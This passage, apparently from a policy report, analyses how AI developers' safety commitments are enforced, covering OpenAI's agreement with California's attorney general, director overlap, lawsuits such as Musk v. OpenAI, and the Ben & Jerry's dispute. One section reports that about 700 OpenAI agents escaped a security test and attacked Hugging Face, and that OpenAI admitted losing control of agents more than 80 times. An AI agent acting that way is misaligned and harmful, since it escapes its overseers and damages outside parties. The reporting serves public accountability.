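| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission | A definite duty, but nobody has published its scope |
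| Separate directors | The committee's chair, and one more director within a year, serve only on the foundation's board | Definite and easy to check |
| Independent directors | They form a majority of the company's board | The company's board decides who is independent |
| Notice | 21 days' warning before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | Definite, but gives the state no veto |
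| Resources | The company supplies the staff, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs, without charge | Definite, and the foundation's board settles disagreements |
| Public report | At least one a year on progress toward the mission | Definite about publishing, loose about content |
| Young users | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks | Almost any measure would satisfy it |

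The memorandum calls these terms "representations", meaning statements the attorney general relied on, but it also introduces them with the words "It is therefore agreed". The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

There is no set penalty for a breach. A judge could presumably order the foundation to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. That would work for a missing director or an unpublished report, but not for a dangerous model that is already in use. Bonta also made his approval conditional on OpenAI having given him complete information, and he reserved all his rights, so in theory he could challenge the restructuring again. But unwinding it after investors have put in well over $100 billion would be so disruptive that the threat is probably credible only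 if OpenAI seriously misled him.

Many of the promises concern the company's conduct, but the memorandum names only the foundation and the attorney general as parties. If the company failed to publish its report, Bonta would have to pursue the foundation for not making it comply. A deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating businesses signed for the foundation, an early sign that little separates the foundation from the company.

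The documents also differ on OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. California's memorandum requires the company to publish these principles, which is weaker than requiring it to follow them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is firmer because it lists the company's use of the principles among the commitments Jennings secured.

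The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) found that the word had disappeared from OpenAI's mission statement in a tax filing for 2024. Rewording a tax form does not change what the state can enforce, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the foundation's certificate of incorporation.

### Why a state official would enforce a mission

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue its directors, so the law gives the job to a public official. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

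An investor can profit by waiving a safety promise that blocks a lucrative release. A developer cannot buy a waiver from an attorney general in the same way, because an attorney general owns no shares and cannot sell the state's consent for personal gain.

The 2025 negotiations support this argument. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Its lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the unusual governance, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Jennings and Bonta nevertheless got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, although they accepted the removal of the profit caps. How much keeping that control cost investors is unclear. SoftBank's finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed", which may mean that SoftBank never expected the foundation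 to use its control.

States have financial interests of their own. In the first clause of the memorandum, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California, and the introduction praises the jobs and tax revenue it brings. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. An official who forced OpenAI to slow down could put some of that money at risk.

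### Nine directors on both boards

In September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. To remove a company director for neglecting safety, the foundation would need votes from that director's fellow board members. All the members of the safety committee except Kolter also serve on the company board they are supposed to check. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business.

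The agreements require only a small reduction in the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain found in early September that OpenAI had not designated one, and that the two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. A second separate director would still leave eight of the ten directors with seats on both. Those who serve on both must take yearly training to ensure that their duties are to the mission, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

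The directors' outside interests are a further problem. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both business customers of OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. By the campaign's count, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. ArcaMax reports that another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to Bonta alleging self-dealing because Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI. None of this proves that a director has put money before safety, but it does mean that "independent", as the memorandum uses it, excludes few people besides OpenAI's own managers.

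There is some evidence that the committee acts. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter said it had formally requested a model delay twice, and that its questions had held up other models. He reported no resistance from the company. This is better evidence of a working safety veto than anything public about Anthropic's trust. Still, the committee has had its authority since September 2024, and without dates for the two delays, it is unclear whether they came before or after the agreements.

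The committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaign found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation could change this, because the memorandum lets it demand staff from the company and lets its board make the final decision on what it needs. Taylor's testimony suggests this was not a priority. He described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

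### Limits of the two offices

The attorneys general can act on a breach only if they notice it. Senior company managers must be available to California's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year, but these meetings are not inspections. Under the memorandum, the foundation must also pay for experts the attorney general hires, but only when they review transactions that require 21 days' notice. Delaware's office hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, for its original review, but judging whether a model can escape its test environment takes different expertise from valuing shares.

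The officials seem to rely on the foundation's own people for technical warnings. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025) that she expected the board's safety expert, Kolter, to report any problem immediately. The California memorandum does not require him to do so, nor does it require OpenAI to report incidents.

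Politics could also weaken enforcement. Voters elect both attorneys general, and successors may have other priorities. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary. Developers cannot pay an official for a waiver, but they can spend money to influence who holds the office. The memorandum would still bind OpenAI under a new attorney general, but that official could decline to use it or agree to terminate it without court approval or a hearing. OpenAI would then still have to deal with Delaware, so having two enforcers gives some protection against a change in either state.

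### The attack on Hugging Face and what followed

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had warnings before the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

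Decisions about whether to stop such a test are safety decisions, so the mission-only rule should have applied to any that reached the company's directors. The campaign could not establish whether the safety committee heard of the earlier escapes or took part in these decisions. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, which is the clearest public use of the foundation's oversight role in the affair.

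In August, OpenAI paused some work on its Astra models until it could meet stricter security requirements. The campaign treats this as an example of OpenAI following its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. In September, according to the Associated Press and Reuters, OpenAI paused more training and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee had the power to halt that release, but management could also have done so alone, so these decisions are not evidence that the agreements worked.

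California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served its own subpoena a year after approving the restructuring. On November 16, Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major developer has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

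The suit shows that an official who approved the restructuring was willing to take OpenAI to court a year later. It is weaker evidence that the agreements themselves constrain OpenAI, because the complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses whether or not they have signed an agreement. Fifteen other states, including Texas and Florida, had already demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Those states relied on consumer-protection and privacy laws.

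Despite the agreements, Bonta also ended up in a dispute with OpenAI over information. Under the memorandum, his office is supposed to receive "timely information" about OpenAI's operations before its regular meetings. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

The penalties he seeks are modest by OpenAI's standards. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or about $42.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost far more. Any money the foundation had to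 pay would come from assets meant for the public.

Another California law, SB 53, fines a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework, because it omits the promise to stop development once a model reaches a critical level of capability and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

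### Changes before a share sale

OpenAI confidentially filed for a public offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). Its finance chief has told employees that it will be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Investors might ask for votes on directors, or for a narrower safety veto. The foundation would have to approve new voting shares, and nearly all of its directors also sit on the board that would propose them.

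California would get 21 days' notice of any change that materially weakened the Class N shares, far less than the year it took to negotiate the original terms. The period starts only once the notice contains all the material facts, so the attorney general could gain time by insisting on more information. A change to the safety committee's authority also requires advance notice, but the memorandum does not specify how many days.

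EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to act before the offering. Economic Security Project reports that the group's letter asked for an independent valuation of the foundation's assets and a review of whether the memorandum protects against conflicts of interest. The timing makes sense because the attorneys general won their concessions in 2025, when OpenAI still needed their approval and had investors waiting. An offering would temporarily give them similar leverage, since OpenAI would have to tell buyers about any serious legal challenge to its structure.

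## Who can enforce a mission commitment in court

State attorneys general can sue a charity that neglects its mission, but normally only the investor who signed a side letter can enforce the promises in it. If a developer is about to break its covenant against releasing a risky model without an independent evaluator's approval, the covenant will stop the release only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, finds out in time and persuades a judge to intervene.

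### From a breach to a court order

The investor has the best chance of discovering a breach early. If the developer must send the evaluator's certificate ten working days before a release, a missing certificate is a warning. Without that clause, the investor may learn of the breach from the product announcement. Other shareholders may inspect a Delaware company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since 2025, though, the law has mostly limited them to formal documents, such as board minutes and papers given to directors. They would probably not see a worrying test result that never reached the board.

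The investor then has to prove that the promise was binding and that the developer broke it or is about to. In Delaware, the investor needs clear and convincing evidence to win specific performance (a court order to keep the promise), which is a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The investor must also show that money would not be an adequate substitute. A breach is easy to prove if the developer failed to deliver a required certificate, but a dispute over whether safeguards were "appropriate" could take weeks of expert testimony.

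A judge can temporarily block a release within days, then decide whether to extend the block until trial. The investor has to show that it has a reasonable chance of winning, that the release threatens harm money could not repair, and that blocking it would do more good than damage. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, can also hold a full trial quickly. Twitter sued Elon Musk there on July 12, 2022, to make him complete his $44 billion purchase, under a contract that allowed specific performance. The court scheduled a trial for October 17, later gave Musk a little more time, and he completed the purchase on October 27 without a trial. Three months is fast for a lawsuit, but a developer could release a model and sell it widely in that time, so the early order blocking release matters most.

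### Why money is a poor remedy

Damages normally compensate the person who sues for their own losses from the breach. Suppose the developer releases the model without approval and earns an extra $5 billion. An investor with 10 percent of the company is about $500 million better off, so it has no loss to claim and might receive a token dollar. If the model instead causes a $1 trillion accident, the investor could claim at most the value of its stake, perhaps $20 billion, from a company that may have nothing left. The victims could claim under the contract only if it gave them rights.

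The parties could agree in advance on the damages for a breach, such as the $10 billion needed to deter the $5 billion release in the earlier example. But American courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and they generally refuse if its purpose is to punish. An investor who gains from the release would struggle to justify $10 billion. Withholding an installment of funding is easier to defend, because the developer has not yet met the condition for receiving it.

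A covenant should therefore provide for an injunction (a court order to stop) and record the parties' agreement that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges often accept such a clause, but it does not bind them. The lawyer Lovell told California Insider that courts prefer to award money when it can settle a dispute and are "very reluctant to get into the underpinnings of corporations". That is a fair warning to someone who wants a judge to dismantle a company, but an order to wait for a certificate is much less intrusive.

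An injunction can still be useful after a model is released if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can switch off access, but not if the developer has published the weights.

### The possible claimants

The investor that signed the covenant has the clearest right to sue, but it may earn more by waiving the covenant. If the investor also sells AI models, as Amazon and Google do, the developer will accuse it of using safety to hold back a competitor. If the judge agrees, they could refuse an injunction under the "unclean hands" defense, which applies when the person seeking the injunction has behaved badly in the same matter.

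A shareholder that did not sign a side letter normally cannot enforce it. The shareholder has a better case if the promise is in the charter. It can also bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, arguing that the directors failed in their duties. Any damages from that suit go to the company.

Boeing's shareholders brought such a suit after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, arguing that the directors had not properly monitored aircraft safety. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. To win such a case, shareholders must show bad faith, for example that the board had no system for hearing about a central risk or knowingly ignored warnings. An AI developer's directors would risk liability if they never asked about dangerous abilities, but they probably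 would not be liable if they read the evaluator's objections, discussed them and approved the release anyway, unless they knowingly broke the law.

A contract can also give rights to a third-party beneficiary, someone who does not sign it. Courts recognize such a right only if the parties intended to benefit that person and this was an important part of their purpose. Investment contracts commonly rule out third-party rights. In 2022 Luigi Crispo, a Twitter shareholder, asked the Court of Chancery to make Musk complete his purchase. The court ruled that he could not, because the merger agreement did not give individual shareholders the right to demand this. A safety covenant could avoid the problem by naming the evaluator or a charity as a beneficiary, giving it the right to seek an injunction, and requiring its consent to any amendment. "Humanity" would be a poor choice of beneficiary because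 it would be unclear who could sue on its behalf.

A donor usually has no financial claim on money already given. The attorney general traditionally enforces a gift's purpose, but a donor who attached conditions may be able to sue as well. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a $1 million gift for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, because the donor had signed an agreement that made the gift conditional. A developer that starts as a nonprofit could offer its founding donors the same kind of agreement.

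Members of the public who hold no shares and are not named in any contract are in the weakest position to enforce a mission commitment. If a model injures them, they may sue for their injuries, but only after the harm, and their claim does not depend on what the developer promised its investors. Before any harm occurs, they have to rely on state officials.

### Mission in an ordinary corporation

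Shareholders can also sue directors for caring too much about a mission. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for 28.4 percent of craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned the rest. eBay knew when it bought its shares that the two men ran the site largely as a community service and charged for only a few types of advertisement.

After eBay opened a competing site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board to adopt three defenses. One was a poison pill, which would heavily dilute eBay if it bought more shares or sold its stake to a single large buyer. Another was a share issue that cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent. The third staggered the directors' terms, which stopped eBay from electing a director by itself.

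In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery canceled the poison pill and the share issue but left the staggered board in place. Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture. The judge, William Chandler, answered that an ordinary corporation is "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends" when other shareholders want a return.

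The decision is narrower than that remark. Chandler left craigslist's owners free to keep its prices low. They lost because they had used the company's powers against another shareholder and could not connect the culture they were defending to the company's value. Directors of an ordinary AI developer could still defend a delay as good for shareholders. They would be at greater legal risk if they admitted that the delay would never benefit shareholders, or if they diluted an investor for objecting to it.

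### Suing a public benefit corporation

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that Delaware created in 2013, have more freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation. They must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, so they can defend a costly delay without claiming that it would eventually benefit shareholders financially.

The same rules make it hard to sue directors who choose profit. A court will accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Share ownership alone creates a conflict only if it would do so in an ordinary corporation. So the roughly $20 billion of stock that each Anthropic founder held at the offer price would not by itself disqualify a founder who sits on the board. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance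 does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the company may shield its directors from paying damages. Directors also owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit.

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI is still private, and 2 percent of it is worth $25 billion at its November valuation. At Anthropic, 2 percent would have been worth about $22 billion at the offer price, but since the company went public, about 24,100 shares have been enough. A moderately wealthy employee or a small fund could own that many.

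Shareholders who are entitled to sue would still have to win. No court appears to have held the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) liable for failing to balance profit with other interests in the 13 years since Delaware introduced the form. This is weak evidence that directors balance well, because few shareholders will pay lawyers to make a company earn less, and courts judge directors by a very lenient standard. A suit would have the best prospects if the directors had approved a release without reading the safety evaluation, because the standard protects only informed decisions. Even a successful suit could at most make the directors decide again more carefully, and they might reach the same decision.

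The law also requires PBCs to disclose little information that could support a lawsuit. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least once every two years. It does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires that.

Delaware has made it easier for a public benefit corporation to become an ordinary company. Conversion once required approval from two-thirds of the shares, but since 2020 a majority of the voting power has been enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The board must propose the change first, so a board loyal to the mission can block it. Musk's xAI, which was a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law, had given up that status by May 2024, but CNBC reported this only in August 2025.

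### Contracts that tie a board's hands

A developer might try to escape a safety covenant by arguing that it was never valid, because only directors may decide when to release a model. Delaware's courts took a similar argument seriously in a case about Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When the bank went public in 2014, it agreed that its board would need approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for many decisions, including issuing shares and taking on large debts (Croke Fairchild, *Implications of decision in West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis*, 2024).

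A pension fund that owned shares in Moelis & Co sued in 2023 over a shareholder's blocking rights, and the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the fund the next year. Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that the court relied on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of the company's business. The law allows exceptions in the charter but not in a private agreement with a shareholder. The American Bar Association's *Annual Survey of Judicial Developments* (2025) lists another 2024 ruling, *Wagner v. BRP Group*, that rejected a shareholder's blocking rights. A side letter that gives an evaluator a veto over releases restricts the board in much the same way, so these decisions cast doubt on whether it is enforceable.

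Delaware's legislature responded within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has allowed a company to sign a contract with current or future shareholders in which it agrees not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of specified people or bodies. The company must receive something in return that the board considers sufficient. The contract cannot include a term that conflicts with the company's charter or would be illegal in one.

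The model covenant seems to fit this section well, because the investor is a shareholder, the release is a specified action, and the evaluator is the body whose consent the company needs. The section would not cover a promise made directly to a charity that owned no shares, although selling the charity one share should fix that. The section also leaves directors' fiduciary duties in place, so a shareholder could still argue that the directors of an ordinary corporation acted disloyally or carelessly when they agreed to the veto. This is another reason for a developer with such a covenant to be a PBC.

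The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the bank appealed and won in January 2026. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the pension fund had sued too late, about nine years after the agreement. The ruling depended on whether the founder's vetoes were void or voidable. A company can ratify a voidable act, and a long delay in suing can protect that act from challenge, but neither is possible with a void act (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court considered the vetoes voidable because the bank could lawfully have put them in its charter.

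According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the vetoes were valid and avoided ruling on the substance of section 122(18). In practice, the decision still helps anyone who holds a safety covenant. Cooley (2026) expects shareholders to find it harder to attack such agreements as invalid on their face. A shareholder who first objected in 2035 to a covenant that a developer signed in 2026 would probably be too late, even if the covenant had been open to challenge at the start.

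### How a right can end without a breach

Most of these rules are irrelevant if the developer can persuade the other party to give up the promise, because the parties to a contract can amend it whenever they agree. OpenAI's profit caps ended this way, without anyone having to break a contract, when investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares. An outsider who had relied on the caps had no vote on the exchange.

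Waiver requires even less than an amendment. The holder of a right must know about it and intend to give it up, but a court can infer that intention from conduct. An investor who accepts three late certificates without complaint may find it harder to object to the fourth. Contracts therefore often include a clause under which tolerating one breach does not excuse the next, though courts can find that the parties waived that clause too.

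Investors can also protect a mission by waiving their right to sue. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), the Court of Chancery accepted in principle that sophisticated investors could promise not to sue over a future sale of the company, except for intentional wrongdoing. The same reasoning could support a promise not to sue directors who delay a model for safety reasons, although no court seems to have ruled on such a promise.

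A merger can end rights that exist only in the charter, as Benchmark found at Juniper. Investors won in *Elliott v. Avatex* (1998) because their charter gave them a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A side letter is more durable in one respect, because the company that survives a merger ordinarily takes on the other's contracts. But many investor rights last only while the investor owns shares, and a cash merger leaves the investor with no shares.

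A developer could also sell its models to another company. Unless the contract required the buyer to accept the same covenant, the investor could then enforce it only against the developer, which would no longer have any models to release. Bankruptcy is a further risk, because a bankrupt company can often stop performing a contract and leave the other party with a claim for money.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

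The best-known attempt to enforce an AI developer's mission came from a donor, Elon Musk. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a broader one in federal court in August. He claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit working for the public's benefit and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business.

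No single signed contract contained these promises. Musk relied on years of messages and on OpenAI's founding certificate, which stated that the nonprofit was not organized for anyone's private gain. In September 2017 he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but he did not promise that OpenAI would never create a for-profit company.

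Musk's lawyers therefore argued that the donations created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use property for a particular charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) describes the central dispute as whether the founders' communications established such a trust and whether Altman and Brockman later violated it. Musk asked the court to direct more than $130 billion ($150 billion in some reports) to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the restructuring.

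In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case was pending, because he had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial. It began on April 27, 2026, six months after OpenAI had restructured through a recapitalization.

*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and notes. Some of it helped Musk, such as a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman wrote that the founders' professed commitment to the nonprofit would have been a lie if they became a benefit corporation three months later. But OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in 2018 he proposed taking control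 through a majority stake or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company.

Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, also testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, which they said had made the nonprofit around $200 billion richer, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That gain answers a complaint that somebody took the charity's money, but it is less of an answer to a donor who wanted a nonprofit laboratory and got a rich foundation with a minority stake in a business.

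Three claims went to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, each with its own filing deadline. California allows three years to sue over a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

| Claim | Defendants | Too late if the claim arose before |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 2021 |
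| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 2022 |
| Helping to breach the trust | Microsoft | November 2021 |

Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had known about plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors agreed that he had sued too late. Under the verdict form, they had to stop there, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a trust. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had unclean hands because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI.

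The jury was advisory because Musk sought remedies that a judge decides. Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and adopted it in an order on May 20. She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies. According to Daily Journal reporter Schrager, the verdict interrupted the first witness, an expert who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Nobody therefore knows whether she would have accepted that figure or been willing to unwind a company worth $852 billion.

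Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested this would be difficult because when he learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Shari Diamond, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which would review the judge's decision instead. Musk asked for an early final judgment so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq had found neither a ruling on that request nor a notice of appeal by August 10.

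Other parts of the case are still going. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, partly by limiting OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals, and OpenAI has filed claims against them. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge to mediate the whole dispute, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports. A separate competition case that Musk's companies brought in Texas is due for trial on March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Neither dispute is likely to settle what OpenAI's founders owed its donors.

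The verdict shows a practical weakness of vague founding promises. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, from the first talks in 2017 to the restructuring of 2025. If a promise does not specify which step would break it, a donor who sues early may have only a weak claim, and one who waits may miss the filing deadline. Musk could afford years of litigation, but very few donors can.

A signed safety covenant would avoid much of this. The promise would be in writing, so nobody would have to reconstruct it from old emails, and releasing a model without the required certificate would be a breach with a clear date. But Musk's case against OpenAI did not involve such a covenant, and it leaves open whether a judge would keep a valuable model off the market to enforce one. OpenAI's investors had signed documents that put the mission ahead of their returns, but those documents protected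 OpenAI from its investors and were not the basis of Musk's claim.

A covenant can also extend the deadline for suing. Delaware ordinarily allows three years to sue over a broken contract, but the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 may agree on up to 20 years. A judge could still refuse an injunction to an investor who waited too long to ask for one.

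## What happened when mission-appointed directors opposed investors

Unlike Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI six years after leaving its board, sitting directors do not need a judge's permission to put a mission ahead of investors' wishes. Two boards have openly tried to do so, and neither got what it wanted. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company, tried to end its sales in Israeli-occupied territory against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

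### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it as a business with a social mission. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever bought the company for $326 million. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms in the merger documents. Unilever became the only shareholder, but nine of the eleven board seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors. An independent director could lose a seat only if a majority of the independent directors requested it.

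Unilever appointed the chief executive, after consulting one or two of these directors, and kept control of finances and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable harm and entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction.

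For two decades this worked well enough to keep disputes private. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors sometimes considered suing but did not.

The arrangement broke down over Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under license since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in occupied territory. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because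 of where they live, so the company probably could not end sales in the settlements without leaving Israel altogether.

Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their mandate, because the company's historical mission concerned issues such as sustainable farming and had to be "nonpartisan". But in the same mission statement, the company promised to eliminate injustices in "local, national and international communities", which could cover almost any cause. The wording was vague enough that the directors could claim authority over the sales and Unilever could deny it.

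### The cost to Unilever and the sale to Zinger

Politicians and investors criticized Unilever, and several American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period in July 2021. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. It is unclear how much of this the directors caused. Unilever also published disappointing results that July, as rising commodity prices reduced its profits. The state funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, according to Gioino, or less than 1 percent of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive left, but the news report they cite links his departure to a failed deal with the drug company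 GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights he needed to run the Israeli business, including the Hebrew versions of the trademarks. His contract as a licensee had six months left, but as an owner he could sell in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The independent directors sued a week later, after the sale had closed. In August a federal judge denied them an injunction because he saw no irreparable harm, despite the clause in the merger agreement.

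The directors won some concessions. Ben & Jerry's stopped profiting from sales in Israel. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million in two installments to human-rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later promised at least another $20 million over ten years for Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. Fried and Reiter describe this as a use of "hold-up power", meaning the directors could make trouble until Unilever paid. The result was still far from the directors' original aim, because the ice cream stayed on sale in the settlements.

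### How the independent directors lost their seats

The settlement soon led to another lawsuit. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued Unilever, alleging that it had blocked further donations, stopped four attempts to speak publicly about the war in Gaza, and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims.

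Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, left in 2025. The directors said Unilever had ousted him for supporting the company's activism, while Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily. The merger terms required Unilever to consult the directors on appointing a chief executive, but not to get their consent. In June Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. Greenfield resigned in September, saying the promised independence was gone.

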